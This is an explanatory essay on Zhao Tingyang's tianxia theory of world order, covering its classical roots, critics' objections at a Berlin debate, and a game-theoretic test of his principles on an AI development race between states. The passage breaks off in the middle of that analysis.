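# Tianxia theory and the global governance of AI and other powerful technologies

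## What tianxia means and how it came into debates about AI

Tianxia (天下) is a classical Chinese term that literally means "under heaven" and is usually translated as "all under heaven". In early texts it means the whole world, or the realm of a ruler who governs with Heaven's approval. Since 2000 the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has used the term in a new sense, for a shared world system that would stand above existing states without abolishing them. He calls this the tianxia system. Since about 2018 he has also argued that humanity will need such a system to control artificial intelligence, and this argument brought the term into discussions of AI governance.

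### The classical word

In *All under Heaven*, a review of Zhao's main book, the historian Zarrow (2025) finds the term tianxia on bronzes of the Zhou dynasty and in early classics such as the *Book of Odes* and the *Analects* of Confucius. The Zhou ruled from about 1046 to 256 BCE, longer than any other Chinese dynasty. After overthrowing the Shang dynasty, their kings held the country together by granting land to relatives and allies. The many small states these grants created ran their own affairs but recognized the king as the highest authority. After 771 BCE the kings lost control of the states, which fought one another until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest in 221 BCE and set up a centralized empire.

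The Zhou also had to justify replacing the Shang. They appealed to the Mandate of Heaven, the idea that Heaven grants the right to rule to a worthy king, the "Son of Heaven", and withdraws it from a bad one. The Confucian philosopher Mencius later took the people's support as the evidence that a ruler held the mandate, so a successful rebel could claim it too.

Some writers used "all under heaven" to mean the whole earth, and others used it to mean only the lands that a Chinese dynasty governed. Most historical sources from around the first century CE onward use the narrower sense, which excludes foreign peoples. English translators have therefore used both "all under heaven" and "empire". Ren (2022), in *Tianxia*, separates geographical, political and international senses of the traditional term and finds China at the centre of all three. The ambiguity matters because a term that includes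 everybody supports very different politics from one that means "our empire".

The term also appeared in modern Chinese politics before Zhao. Rigby, in *Tianxia 天下*, notes that Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese Republic, used "the world is for all" (*tianxia wei gong*) as a slogan. During the brief political thaw of 1956–57, the editor Chu Anping used the word to criticize the Communist Party, warning that China had become a "Party Empire" (*dang tianxia*). The authorities labeled Chu a rightist, and the term largely dropped out of public discussion until scholars took it up again.

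### Zhao's three senses

*Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia, 天下)* (Zhao, 2006) gives tianxia three meanings. It is the earth, or all the land under the sky. It is also *minxin*, "the people's heart", by which Zhao means the general acceptance that makes a political order legitimate. Finally, it is a world institution, a political system for the whole planet modelled on a family. His later essays call these the physical, psychological and political worlds. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* (2018), Zhao wrote that the world achieves tianxia only when the three coincide.

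Under this definition, conquest alone cannot produce tianxia. Zhao argued again in 2009, in *A political world philosophy in terms of all under heaven tian xia*, that an empire that ruled the entire globe could still lack the hearts of its people. He calls our own planet a "non-world" because it has the land but neither the institution nor the acceptance. He does not think the United Nations fills this gap, since states go there to bargain for their own interests.

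*Minxin*, the people's heart, is the hardest of the three to define. In the 2006 paper, Zhao argues that it shows in social trends, and above all in whether people freely follow a government. He thinks careful observation of these trends tracks public choice better than elections do, because money and media distort elections. He also describes an "unspoken theory" in the Chinese tradition that most people do not know what is best for them but an elite does. This raises the question of who does the observing. In the same paper, Zhao answers that in the tradition the evidence was considered plain to see, and the concern was whether rulers sincerely cared. He has since proposed a voting scheme, "smart democracy", in which the public chooses what is desirable and expert committees decide what is feasible.

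All three senses also share the principle of *wuwai*, or "no outside", under which a world order must include everyone, so that nobody counts as a foreigner to it or as a natural enemy. In Zarrow's summary, Zhao's historical example is the minister who fell from favour in one Zhou state and moved to another, which changed his employer but did not take him "outside".

Zhao wrote in 2006 that the empire of all-under-heaven "has never really existed", and in 2018 that the Zhou practised the only tianxia system in history. The two statements can be reconciled because he thinks the Zhou came close to such an order within the part of the world they knew, and that the Qin conquest ended the system but not the ideal. He does not propose to restore that system. Zhao (2024), in *Система «Тянься» для будущего мира и мира в будущем*, an interview with a Russian journal, explained that his version removes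 the hierarchy and the single ruler from the ancient concept and leaves a network with no one centre. This is a large change, and critics can reasonably ask how much of the old idea remains.

### Zhao and his books

Zhao was already an established philosopher when he took up the subject. He studied at Renmin University and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's academy for the social sciences and humanities, and he is now a professor at its Institute of Philosophy. Noema's *Zhao Tingyang*, a profile page at the magazine that carries some of his essays, also lists him as a senior fellow of the Berggruen research institute at Peking University.

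Zhao Tingyang first set out the theory in an article in 2000. His 2005 book, *The Tianxia System: An Introduction to the Philosophy of a World Institution*, sold very well in China and, according to a Chinese scholar quoted by Rigby, made him "a star" there. A short volume in English, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* (2019), draws on the 2005 book and two later ones, according to its review in Asian Review of Books. Zhao now regards the 2005 book as an introduction that lacked a full theory. He considers the full theory to be in a second Chinese book, published in 2016 and translated by Joseph Harroff as *All under Heaven* (2021). Its main addition is what Zhao calls an ontology of coexistence, the claim that nothing exists alone, so to exist is already to coexist.

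From that claim he draws three "constitutional concepts", meaning basic principles for a world system rather than articles of a legal text. He summarized them for the sociologist Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*:

1. Internalization of the world: all countries belong to one system, so that none can push the costs of its acts onto outsiders.
2. Relational rationality: reducing mutual hostility comes before maximizing one's own exclusive gain.
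3. Confucian improvement: one party gains if and only if every other party gains too.

These ideas rest on Zhao's unusual definition of politics as the art of "changing hostility into hospitality". In his view, a government that only identifies enemies and fights them is waging a kind of war.

### Why AI raises the question

Sovereignty is the final authority that a state claims within its own borders. Since every state claims it, no government rules over them all. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, though it can be fairly orderly. States still sign treaties, but each has to judge for itself whether the others are keeping their word and what to do if they are not. Zhao would leave states their sovereignty in most matters and add a "world sovereignty" for questions that affect all of humanity.

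AI plausibly raises such a question. A company may train a model in one country that people in a hundred others use or misuse, so one government's rules cannot contain the harm. Developers are also competing, and a state that made its own companies slow down for safety would put them at an immediate disadvantage, with no assurance that its rivals would slow down too. No institution has the power to inspect everyone's laboratories or order a halt.

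Much of this holds for climate change and pandemics too, and Zhao lists both, along with technological risks, among the problems a new tianxia should solve. AI stands out for him because he believes that a sufficiently advanced system could endanger human existence. English-language AI researchers met this argument in 2018, when Ding presented a long essay by Zhao in *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of a newsletter of translations from Chinese. (The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a serious academic topic.) In the essay, Zhao discusses nearer problems, including unemployment and AI weapons, before turning to superintelligence. He calls for technical safeguards against it and for a new kind of politics, the tianxia system. He returned to the subject in a 2022 Chinese book. Xuejian Zhou's review of it, *The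 Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Zhao's view that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. Zhou thinks the system would mainly be useful as a global authority that could limit high-risk activities.

However, Zhao said in the Russian interview that the tianxia system must itself wait for further progress in AI and for new energy sources such as controlled fusion. AI is therefore both a reason to want the system and one of the conditions for building it, and it is unclear what should keep people safe in the meantime.

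Governments have so far built something much more modest. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments'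 wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither WAICO nor these bilateral agreements put an authority above Washington or Beijing. In October, the two governments were competing to set the AI agenda for their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

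### Classical idea, modern theory, state policy

"Tianxia" can refer to a classical idea, a modern theory or Chinese government policy, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the others. WAICO is a Chinese initiative and Zhao is a Chinese philosopher with a post at a state academy, but these facts don't by themselves show that the initiative reflects his theory.

The classical idea of tianxia comes from the texts and institutions of ancient and imperial China. It included a hierarchy headed by a Son of Heaven and, for most of its history, a distinction between the civilized and the barbarian.

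Zhao's theory is a proposal for the future. He told his Russian interviewer that it is political philosophy, certainly not a form of diplomacy, and that the world does not yet meet the conditions for it. In *Tianxia*, his 2020 exchange with the French philosopher Régis Debray, he wrote that it is no more a Chinese project to dominate others than Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace was a German one. Xu, another modern theorist of tianxia, proposes a "new tianxia" in *The New Tianxia* as a remedy for nationalism, which he thinks has become the dominant way of thinking among Chinese officials and ordinary people.

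The Chinese government's official slogan for the world order it wants is "community with a shared future". Zhao says in the same Russian interview that tianxia is not a community. As he uses the word, a community needs common beliefs and values, whereas a shared system only needs its members to be compatible, meaning able to exist side by side. Whether or not he had the slogan in mind, the two ideas differ in substance.

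Still, there are reasons for the confusion. Xi told a meeting of political parties in 2017 that the Chinese nation had always hoped for "one family under heaven", which is close to Zhao's language. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) presents Zhao as the leading advocate of tianxia, which it says serves the Chinese state chiefly by discrediting the American-led order. Zarrow, though critical of Zhao's account of history, disagrees. He thinks that some of the wider tianxia literature provides cover for Chinese expansion but that Zhao's work clearly does not. Rigby quotes Yan Xuetong, a prominent international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, as saying that Zhao's books are "about philosophy, rather than about the real world".

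The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. Ancient texts, archaeology and the record of China's dealings with its neighbours bear on what the classical idea meant and how inclusive it was in practice. If emperors mostly used the language of tianxia to justify conquest, Zhao loses a historical precedent, since he relies on the Zhou as one. His three principles could still hold, because they depend on philosophical argument and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Zhao himself invites a game-theoretic test when he claims, in the 2018 essay, that a strategy of coexistence is the only one that still benefits those who use it once everybody has copied it.

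Zhao's books cannot settle claims about Beijing's intentions. Evidence for those claims has to come from the wording of official documents, the behaviour of Chinese institutions when interests collide, and surveys of how people in other countries see those institutions. A cynical act by a Chinese diplomat, in turn, cannot refute Zhao's proposal for a system that nobody has built. The hardest claim to test is that a world authority would make AI safer, since no such authority has ever existed. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning about incentives and the record of existing, weaker international bodies.

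## The philosophical case for a political order above states

Zhao's case for a world system starts a long way from politics, with a claim about what it is to exist. He makes the case in pieces, across several essays and interviews. Put together, the pieces come to four premises:

1. To exist is to exist with others.
2. Anyone who wants to go on existing must therefore make coexistence secure.
3. International politics works by deterrence, sanctions and war, and so cannot make coexistence secure.
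4. Problems on the scale of the world need a political unit on the scale of the world.

If all four claims are true, humanity needs a political order above states. But the claim about existing with others is metaphysical and the claim about deterrence is closer to a historical one, so a reader could easily accept one and reject the other.

Zhao defended the argument on 4 November 2019 at the Free University of Berlin, where he discussed the German edition of his main book with ten scholars, most of them philosophers. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, gives extracts from the exchange. Even the European speakers' remarks appear in Chinese, so all English quotations from it are translations.

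### Existing with others

Zhao (2012), in *The Ontology of Coexistence*, starts by distinguishing two Chinese words, *wu*, a thing, and *shi*, something that somebody has done. A stone is a thing, while marriages, debts and borders are deeds, and human life consists mostly of deeds. René Descartes looked for certainty in the solitary mind and found "I think, therefore I am", which Zhao replaces with "I do, therefore I am". He argues that doing, unlike thinking, always involves other people, because an act achieves little until others cooperate or at least respond. For instance, a person can be good only by being good to someone. Zhao concludes that coexistence comes before existence.

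In Berlin, Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked Zhao whether the conditions of fair coexistence follow from the logic of cooperation itself. He answered in three steps, starting with the invention of the word "not". "Being is being" raises no question, but a creature that can say "not" can imagine things being otherwise, and then it has to choose how to exist. Second, a creature aware of its own existence wants to go on existing, and it can only exist among others. Third, it should therefore put mutual security first. Zhao thinks this requires Confucian improvement, in which all parties gain together.

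Much of this is hard to deny. Everyone, even a hermit, was raised by other people and learned a language from them. The wish to last is less universal than Zhao suggests, since martyrs give it up and Czechoslovakia peacefully voted to dissolve itself, but most people and states have it.

Each person needs some others, but it doesn't follow that each person needs all others. Gangs of robbers and military alliances depend on their members, but they don't have to live in peace with everyone else. Zhao needs the stronger claim because his world order has no outside. To support it, he has to add that trade and technology have tied everyone's safety together in the modern world. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim, and it applies more to pandemics than to local famines.

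"Coexistence" is also ambiguous. It can mean simply living alongside one another, or living together on decent terms. A slave and a slave-owner coexist in the first sense. In *Berlin debates*, Ralph Weber, of the University of Basel, raised a related worry that Zhao blurs what is with what ought to be, so the theory's claims can be strengthened or weakened as convenient. Zhao replied that David Hume's rule, that no "ought" follows from an "is", holds for knowledge of nature but not for what humans create. He argued that institutions exist because people chose them from among the things they thought ought to exist. This is a fair description of how institutions come about, but it doesn't show which ones are good, since people also chose to create slavery.

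Stefan Gosepath, of the Free University, used the same problem to challenge Zhao's second premise. If one party is strong enough to dominate the others for a long time, and has an ideology that makes its rule look justified, keeping the others down may be its most rational policy. It would have secured its own existence among others, which is all the premise requires.

Zhao agreed entirely about the danger. He cited the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, who imagined a universe full of alien civilizations with no morality, and answered that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak. Zhao called the fact that all humans are weak humanity's "ontological luck" (translated).

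This is a large concession. It implies that coexistence is prudent for states that cannot count on winning, but the argument gives little reason to coexist to those that can. A state with a decisive lead in military AI might come to believe that it could count on winning.

### What deterrence can and cannot do

Zhao told the Berlin meeting that international politics is an ineffective game of deterrence, sanctions, intervention, balancing, cold war and war, and that it has never resolved a deep conflict. His explanation, given in his 2018 essay, is that rivals soon copy any winning strategy, so a hostile strategy that worked for one state is then used against it from all sides. In *The Ontology of Coexistence* he turned this into a principle of "no negative retribution", under which a policy is suspect if it would harm its users once everyone adopted it. Arms races, trade wars and the overuse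 of natural resources all fail this test.

"Never" is too strong as a historical claim. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet they now share a currency as a result of treaties between states. Zhao's list of methods omits treaties, trade and arbitration. He replies that this kind of peace works only between countries with similar values, religions and political systems. But the United States and the Soviet Union were not similar, and deterrence helped keep them from going to war with each other for four decades.

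Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, found a further difficulty in Zhao's book. Zhao accepts that a contest of wits settles into a stable equilibrium once everyone has run out of clever moves, which would mean that stability is possible without trust.

Still, stability is a lower standard than security. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, and one failure could do irreparable harm. Deterrence also works only on those deciding whether to attack, so it has no effect on a virus and does little about pollution. Zhao's premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Threats can sometimes protect states from deliberate aggression, but they cannot protect anyone from harm that spreads by accident or as a by-product of ordinary business.

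### A political unit as large as the problem

Zhao wants a world order with no outside because of harms like these. In *A political world philosophy in terms of all under heaven tian xia*, he illustrates the principle with an old story. A man from the state of Jing lost his bow and didn't look for it, since another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought he should have left out "Jing": one man lost a bow and another man found it. Laozi, the legendary founder of Daoism, left out "man" as well. Each time the group widens, there are fewer people whose gain counts as a loss to "us". Zhao's politics doesn't need to go as far as Laozi did, since a world order is presumably for people.

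Zhao also gives a practical reason. He quotes Lü Buwei, a minister of the state of Qin in the third century BCE, who held that no state can be safe if the world is in disorder. As long as there is an outside, trouble can come from it, however well a country governs itself.

The internalization of the world, the first of Zhao's three principles, draws on the economic concept of a negative externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on others. For example, a chemical plant might save money by dumping its waste into a river, causing fishing villages across the border to lose their catch. The plant's government has little reason to act, because its own country gets the taxes and jobs while another country bears the loss. An authority answerable to both countries would have to consider the villages' losses as well as the jobs. Zhao himself compared the system to Noah's Ark in his Russian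 interview, and in his exchange with Debray he used the example of the coronavirus pandemic, in which nobody was safe until everybody was.

Putting everyone inside one system is not enough to produce this result, however, since factories often pollute rivers within their own countries. Internalizing the cost requires a rule that makes the polluter pay and somebody to enforce it. Inclusion gives the fishing villages a place to demand such a rule, but the factory's owners may have more legal resources to oppose it.

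A single authority is not always necessary, either. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, sovereign states have phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty also barred its members from trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing that trade. Asian Review of Books lists a similar condition for Zhao's system, that the benefits of joining should outweigh those of staying outside. The ozone treaty met this condition without creating an authority above its member states.

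Zhao's deeper reason for a world-sized unit comes from chapter 54 of the *Daodejing*, the book attributed to Laozi. The chapter advises readers to look at each person as a person and each family as a family, and so on through the village and the state up to all under heaven. Zhao takes this as a rule for political knowledge. Some interests are visible only at their own scale. For example, reports from fifty governments on how many fish their fleets need don't show how many fish the ocean can spare.

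Laozi's advice to view the world as a world is good, but it doesn't establish the need for a world authority. A climate scientist can take that view without governing anyone, and a world council of national appointees might never take it. Zhao sees that risk in the United Nations, which he calls an agora without a polis, meaning a place for public debate without a political community that can act on the result. To justify a world authority, he also has to show that treaties between states will fail.

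Zhao's argument is strongest where one defector can ruin the outcome for everybody. A country that cheated on the ozone treaty would have slowed the recovery, but a country that let a dangerous engineered virus escape could undo everyone else's precautions in a few weeks. Zhao's list of problems that no country can control locally includes nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and AI, which are plausibly more like the virus than the ozone case. It also includes financial crises and climate change, where partial cooperation still does some good.

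### Compatibility without agreement

A political unit on this scale would contain every religion and ideology. Zhao doesn't expect them to converge, but asks for *he*, which translators usually render as "harmony" and Zhao prefers to call compatibility, or "compossibility".

The word "compossible" comes from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). He noticed that two things can each be possible without being possible together. An island could be uninhabited or home to a busy port, but it can't be both at once. Things that can exist in the same world are compossible, and Leibniz thought God had created the richest collection of them. Zhao applies this standard to politics. For him, the best order has room for the greatest variety of peoples and cultures that can exist side by side, with no culture imposing its values on the rest.

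He finds the same thought in a Chinese debate from around 530 BCE. A duke said he most appreciated people who agreed with him, because agreement was harmony. His minister Yanzi replied that harmony is more like a well-made soup, and that nobody would eat a soup of water flavoured with water.

Compossibility makes the idea clearer than "harmony" does and rules out forced uniformity, but it also excludes some combinations. Two faiths that each demand the sole right to make law for the same city are not compossible, so at least one of them will have to give something up. Leibniz could leave the choice to God, but Robin Celikates, of the Free University, asked who makes it in Zhao's world. He pointed out that deciding what harmony or the common interest requires is itself a political act, and often what people are fighting about. Zhao answered that compatibility is a purely theoretical concept,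 a state in which different things exist together, and that it does not represent the values of any particular culture. That is true of the definition, but applying it still requires somebody to decide which faith gives way, since several different settlements may be compatible.

Zhao also gives *he* a much stronger meaning. *A political world philosophy* contrasts it with "live and let live" and defines it as a relation in which each side's fortunes rise and fall with the other's. Two countries can be compatible for centuries while one grows rich and the other stays poor. If harmony means shared fortunes, a tianxia system has to do far more than keep the peace, and the Leibnizian argument for compatibility doesn't justify that larger task.

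### Enemies, friends and the Golden Rule

Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. In *The Concept of the Political* he argued that an enemy need not be wicked or personally hated, only alien in a way that could, in the extreme case, lead to war. For Schmitt, a world in which nobody could become an enemy would have no politics.

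Zhao considers this an honest account of where Western political thought leads if it starts from separate individuals. He defines politics as the art of changing hostility into hospitality, which reverses Schmitt's definition.

A definition cannot settle this dispute, because governments both make enemies and make peace with them, and Zhao and Schmitt mainly disagree about which of these is politics working properly. Zhao's definition sets a better goal, but it gives no assurance that every enemy can be turned into a friend. Schmitt also warned that a power fighting in the name of humanity tends to treat its opponent as an outlaw rather than as an enemy with whom it might one day sign a peace treaty. This objection applies directly to an order with no outside. Zhao's own account of the ancient Zhou design includes such a power, since the central government could lead "punitive expeditions"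 against a sub-state that broke universal law. One can reply that police arrest burglars without denying their humanity, which is a good reply as long as the burglars live under a law they have some reason to accept.

For strangers to become friends, someone also has to decide what counts as friendly treatment. Confucius's version of the Golden Rule is that people should not do to others what they would not want others to do to them. Zhao thinks this lets the person acting decide. He told Hanafi that he would rewrite it to forbid treating people in ways that they themselves would not want. In Chinese, this changes a single character, from "oneself" to "others".

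The two rules can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the people of one country are happy to receive foreign missionaries, but the people of a neighboring country are not. The traditional rule gives the first country no reason to avoid sending missionaries to the second, since it would not mind receiving some itself, but Zhao's rule forbids sending them. Such cases matter to Zhao because he objects to any universalism in which one culture exports its own values.

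Other philosophers have defended the same principle as the "copper rule", but it creates a problem for a theory of world order. Suppose a government would accept foreign inspectors in its own biological laboratories and wants to send inspectors to its neighbour's. The traditional rule allows this, but under Zhao's rule the neighbour can refuse simply by saying that it would not like it. The neighbour seems to be breaking the rule too, by exposing other people to a risk they do not want. The rule then forbids both the inspection and the laboratory. It is strictly symmetric, as Zhao says, but it provides no way to rank the two objections.

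### Minxin and the circle

One solution would be to count only objections based on what people need, not on what they merely want. Zhao draws this distinction in his account of *minxin* ("the people's heart") as the basis of legitimacy.

Zhao deliberately chose the heart over the mind. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hopes that people can reach agreement through honest discussion in which the better argument wins. In *The Ontology of Coexistence*, Zhao objects that people can understand each other's positions perfectly and still refuse to accept them. People will not bargain over their faith, values and feelings, and they respond more to what others do than to what others say. A world order would therefore have to win people over by benefiting them.

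Pfannkuche thought that this account of legitimacy goes round in a circle. He set it out in steps:

1. A system of rules is legitimate if everybody agrees to it. In practice this never happens.
2. So a system is legitimate if the majority agrees to it. But majorities do not reliably choose what is best for the public, or even for themselves.
3. So a system is legitimate only if it expresses *minxin*. But *minxin* means norms that are good for everyone and that everyone will therefore accept.

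This leads back to universal agreement, which was impossible at the start. Pfannkuche advised settling for majority rule in most cases, with public deliberation to guard against a tyranny of the majority. He would protect minorities by letting people move freely and allowing regions to have different laws.

Zhao replied, "I must admit that my basic assumptions do contain a circular argument" (translated). He said that he used to be afraid of circular arguments, but had come to think that perhaps no philosophical theory avoids them, and that life doesn't obey logic anyway. He added that even the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly built his geometry on basic concepts that define one another. He also granted that *minxin* is as vague as the "general will", Jean-Jacques Rousseau's term for what a people wills for its common good.

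The comparison with Hilbert doesn't help him much. Hilbert left "point" and "line" undefined and let his axioms fix the relations between them, but we can still check whether a theorem follows from those axioms. We can settle very little with the definition of *minxin*. If two movements propose rival world constitutions and each claims to have the people's heart, we can't use the definition to determine which is right.

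Zhao has a better defence, which his reply partly gives. The argument is circular only if "everybody agrees" means the same thing in both places. Pfannkuche starts from actual agreement, such as people give by voting or signing. *Minxin* could instead mean what people *would* accept if they attended to their real needs. Zhao compares this to a teacher whose students may not want to learn what is worth teaching them. This reading avoids the circularity, but it requires somebody to know what people need better than they know it themselves.

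Christian Neuhäuser, of the Technical University of Dortmund, pressed this point for the world as a whole. He asked what *minxin* is and how a world order could obtain it, which institutions and actors would spread the values it requires, and which values could win over both the reason and the hearts of everyone alive. He suggested human rights as a candidate and asked what procedure might turn them into *minxin*.

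Zhao conceded more here than anywhere else in the debate. He said that the comparison with Rousseau was wrong and that he regretted making it. He also said that *minxin* had never had a proper definition, and offered a rough one: whatever meets the needs of all and so wins general acceptance. He proposed that everyone receive all human rights at birth, as if on credit, and that anyone who violated another person's right lose the corresponding right. This is a suggestion about what people might accept, but Zhao offered no method for finding out whether they do, which Neuhäuser had asked about. His voting scheme, smart democracy, comes closest to such a method, but it lets experts make the final decision.

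He told Müller more frankly that no existing constitution has ever had everyone's consent, so the nearest substitute for that consent is a system chosen through reasoning. This gives reason the role that *minxin* was supposed to have.

Gosepath had already warned that Confucian ethics assumes a father knows what is best for his family and a ruler knows what is best for the people. If the people know too little to judge their ruler, their acceptance proves nothing, and if they know enough, it is unclear why they should obey. Zhao agreed that hierarchy is a serious fault in Confucian ethics and said that he had set out to remove it, but the idea of a teacher who knows what the students need brings some of that hierarchy back.

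Zhao's theory also depends more on *minxin* than it once did. In the 2009 paper, Zhao presented with approval a Chinese tradition in which a political system is valid if and only if it is also a suitable ethical system. In Berlin, Celikates objected that this would make tianxia a moral ideal rather than a political one. Zhao then agreed that ethics cannot establish political legitimacy, and described the ethical value of his system as a by-product. The legitimacy of a world order then has to come from people accepting it.

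Traditionally, the evidence that people accept a government is whether they freely follow it or leave, and this test works reasonably well for states. People moved out of East Germany in such numbers that the government built a wall to stop them. The test could not show whether people accept a world order with no outside, because someone who left one country for another would still live under it. Surveys and referendums could partly replace the test, but they measure what people want, which Zhao distrusts.

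The four premises support a more modest conclusion than Zhao's. Some dangers can reach everyone wherever they begin, and deterrence does not prevent the unintended ones. Every state that cannot isolate itself from them therefore has a reason to want common rules that apply wherever such dangers can start. This argument needs no ontology, and it gives good grounds for including every relevant country. It does not establish that the rules must come from an authority above states. Whether such an authority is needed depends on how badly treaties perform in each case, and the argument leaves open who could rightfully hold it. Zhao himself acknowledged to Müller that his derivation fixes only a starting point and does not yield the most effective strategy in practice, and he was willing to call his logic of cooperation "detached from reality" (translated).

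## Relational rationality and Confucian improvement tested on an AI race

Two of Zhao's three constitutional principles concern incentives, so game theory can test them whether or not his ontology is right. Confucian improvement is a standard for judging changes, which requires that all parties gain together. The other principle, relational rationality, is a rule for making choices that puts reducing hostility ahead of exclusive gain. A race to build advanced AI is a hard case for both because each side would like to be the only one racing. The payoffs in the examples are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, since nobody has measured what a real race is worth to the states or companies in it.

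### Pareto and Confucian improvement

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, so some parties may gain nothing. Zhao's stricter standard comes from a line in the *Analects*, in which a good person who wants to be established helps others to be established too. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that he reads the line as an "if and only if".

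Let Δᵢ be the change in the welfare of party i. Then:

- A change is a Pareto improvement if Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every party and Δᵢ > 0 for at least one.
- A change is a Confucian improvement if Δᵢ > 0 for every party.

Zhao usually words the standard as a conditional, as when he told Hanafi that everyone gets a Pareto improvement if anyone gets one. Read literally, this conditional would be satisfied by a change that harmed everybody, because nobody would gain. If we also require that somebody gain, it reduces to the formula above, which economists already know as a strong Pareto improvement. The new part is Zhao's proposal to make it a constitutional principle for the world.

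Suppose three states can share an AI system that designs medicines. States A and B have the laboratories to use it and gain 10 each, while state C has none and gains 0. This is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one, because C gains nothing. If A and B each transfer 1 to C, the gains become 9, 9 and 2, which meets Zhao's standard. Gains of 18, 1 and 1 also meet it, with the same total of 20, but they put A far ahead of the others. Even a transfer of 0.1 from A to C would be enough, making the gains 9.9, 10 and 0.1. So where winners can transfer some of their gains, the stricter standard may require them to give up almost nothing, and C's share depends on how well it can bargain.

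Pfannkuche objected in Berlin that Pareto improvement cannot be a standard of justice, because even slavery allows Pareto improvements. The same is true of Confucian improvement, since a slave-owner could grow much richer and feed the slaves slightly better. Gosepath added that Zhao's standard does not make the gains equal or bring everyone up to an equal level. Zhao accepted both points. He said that he had never promised equality, that too much of it could lead to a "heat death" of civilization (translated), and that his standard is still better than the alternatives. One alternative is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Zhao's standard protects the weak better than that test, because they must actually receive something.

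Zhao also doesn't separate two ways of using the standard. It could rank outcomes, so that one is better than another if everyone is better off in it. This ranking leaves many pairs undecided, including 9, 9, 2 and 18, 1, 1. Or it could be a rule that allows a change only if everyone gains from it, which gives every party a veto. State C could use its veto to demand a share of the medicines, but a factory owner who loses money when a river is cleaned up could use the same veto to demand compensation for no longer polluting it. Müller asked what baseline defines an advantage. The answer matters here because the clean-up harms the owner if the baseline is a polluted river, but only ends the owner's harm to others if the baseline is a clean one.

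Zhao calls the principle "constitutional", which suggests he means it as a rule. In an AI race, the two uses lead to different advice.

### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose two sides are developing AI. Each can either race or restrain itself by going slowly enough to test its systems properly. The table gives one side's payoff for each combination of choices, and the game is the same for the other side.

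| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 8 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10 | 4 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 10 is more than 8 and 4 is more than 0. Game theorists therefore call racing the dominant strategy. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 4 each, although they could have had 8 each if neither had raced.

Confucian improvement ranks the outcomes here correctly. Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint counts as an improvement because it raises both sides from 4 to 8. Breaking away from mutual restraint to race alone doesn't count, because it raises one side from 8 to 10 but lowers the other from 8 to 0.

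If Confucian improvement is treated as a rule on changes, it would forbid either side from leaving the race first. The side that stops falls from 4 to 0 while its rival rises from 4 to 10, which isn't a Confucian improvement. The rule would allow only a joint move to mutual restraint, which each side will make only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Zhao tests a strategy by whether it still benefits its users once everybody has copied it. This imitation test has a similar gap. Coexistence does better on this test, as he expects, because racing earns 10 until the rival copies it and 4 afterwards, while restraint earns 8 once both sides have adopted it. But a side that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, and nobody looking for a successful strategy would copy that. The test compares the results after each strategy has spread and gives no reason to think that restraint will start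 to spread.

Relational rationality might work by changing what the two sides in an AI race want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) helps make this exact by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. If the coefficient is above zero, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the lowest workable level.

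If each side in the table likewise subtracts the other's whole payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 8 − 8 = 0 to each and mutual racing is worth 4 − 4 = 0. No Confucian improvement then exists, because one side can gain only what the other loses. Zhao's standard therefore assumes that states care about more than their lead over one another. If each side instead added more than a quarter of the other's payoff to its own, restraint would be the better reply to restraint. If each added more than two-thirds, restraint would be better whatever the other side did.

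Hostility thus makes a great deal of difference, and Zhao is right to treat it as something that politics can change. But giving weight to a rival's payoff is a form of altruism, and Zhao told Müller that altruism is too rare and too fragile to support a social order. He also told Gosepath that relational rationality takes its place beside individual rationality and doesn't replace it. A state facing a racing rival would then have one kind of reason to restrain itself and another to race. Zhao's definition gives priority to the relational one, at a price of 4 in this game. (The international relations scholar Qin Yaqing has a separate relational theory, which is mainly about how states behave.)

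### Accident risk and the appeal to risk aversion

Zhao argues that putting mutual security first is the risk-averse choice for anyone who wants to keep existing among others. AI looks like a good case for this argument, since a side that rushes is more likely to cause an accident. Suppose we subtract 3 from the payoff of each side that races, to account for that risk.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
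|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 8 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 1 |

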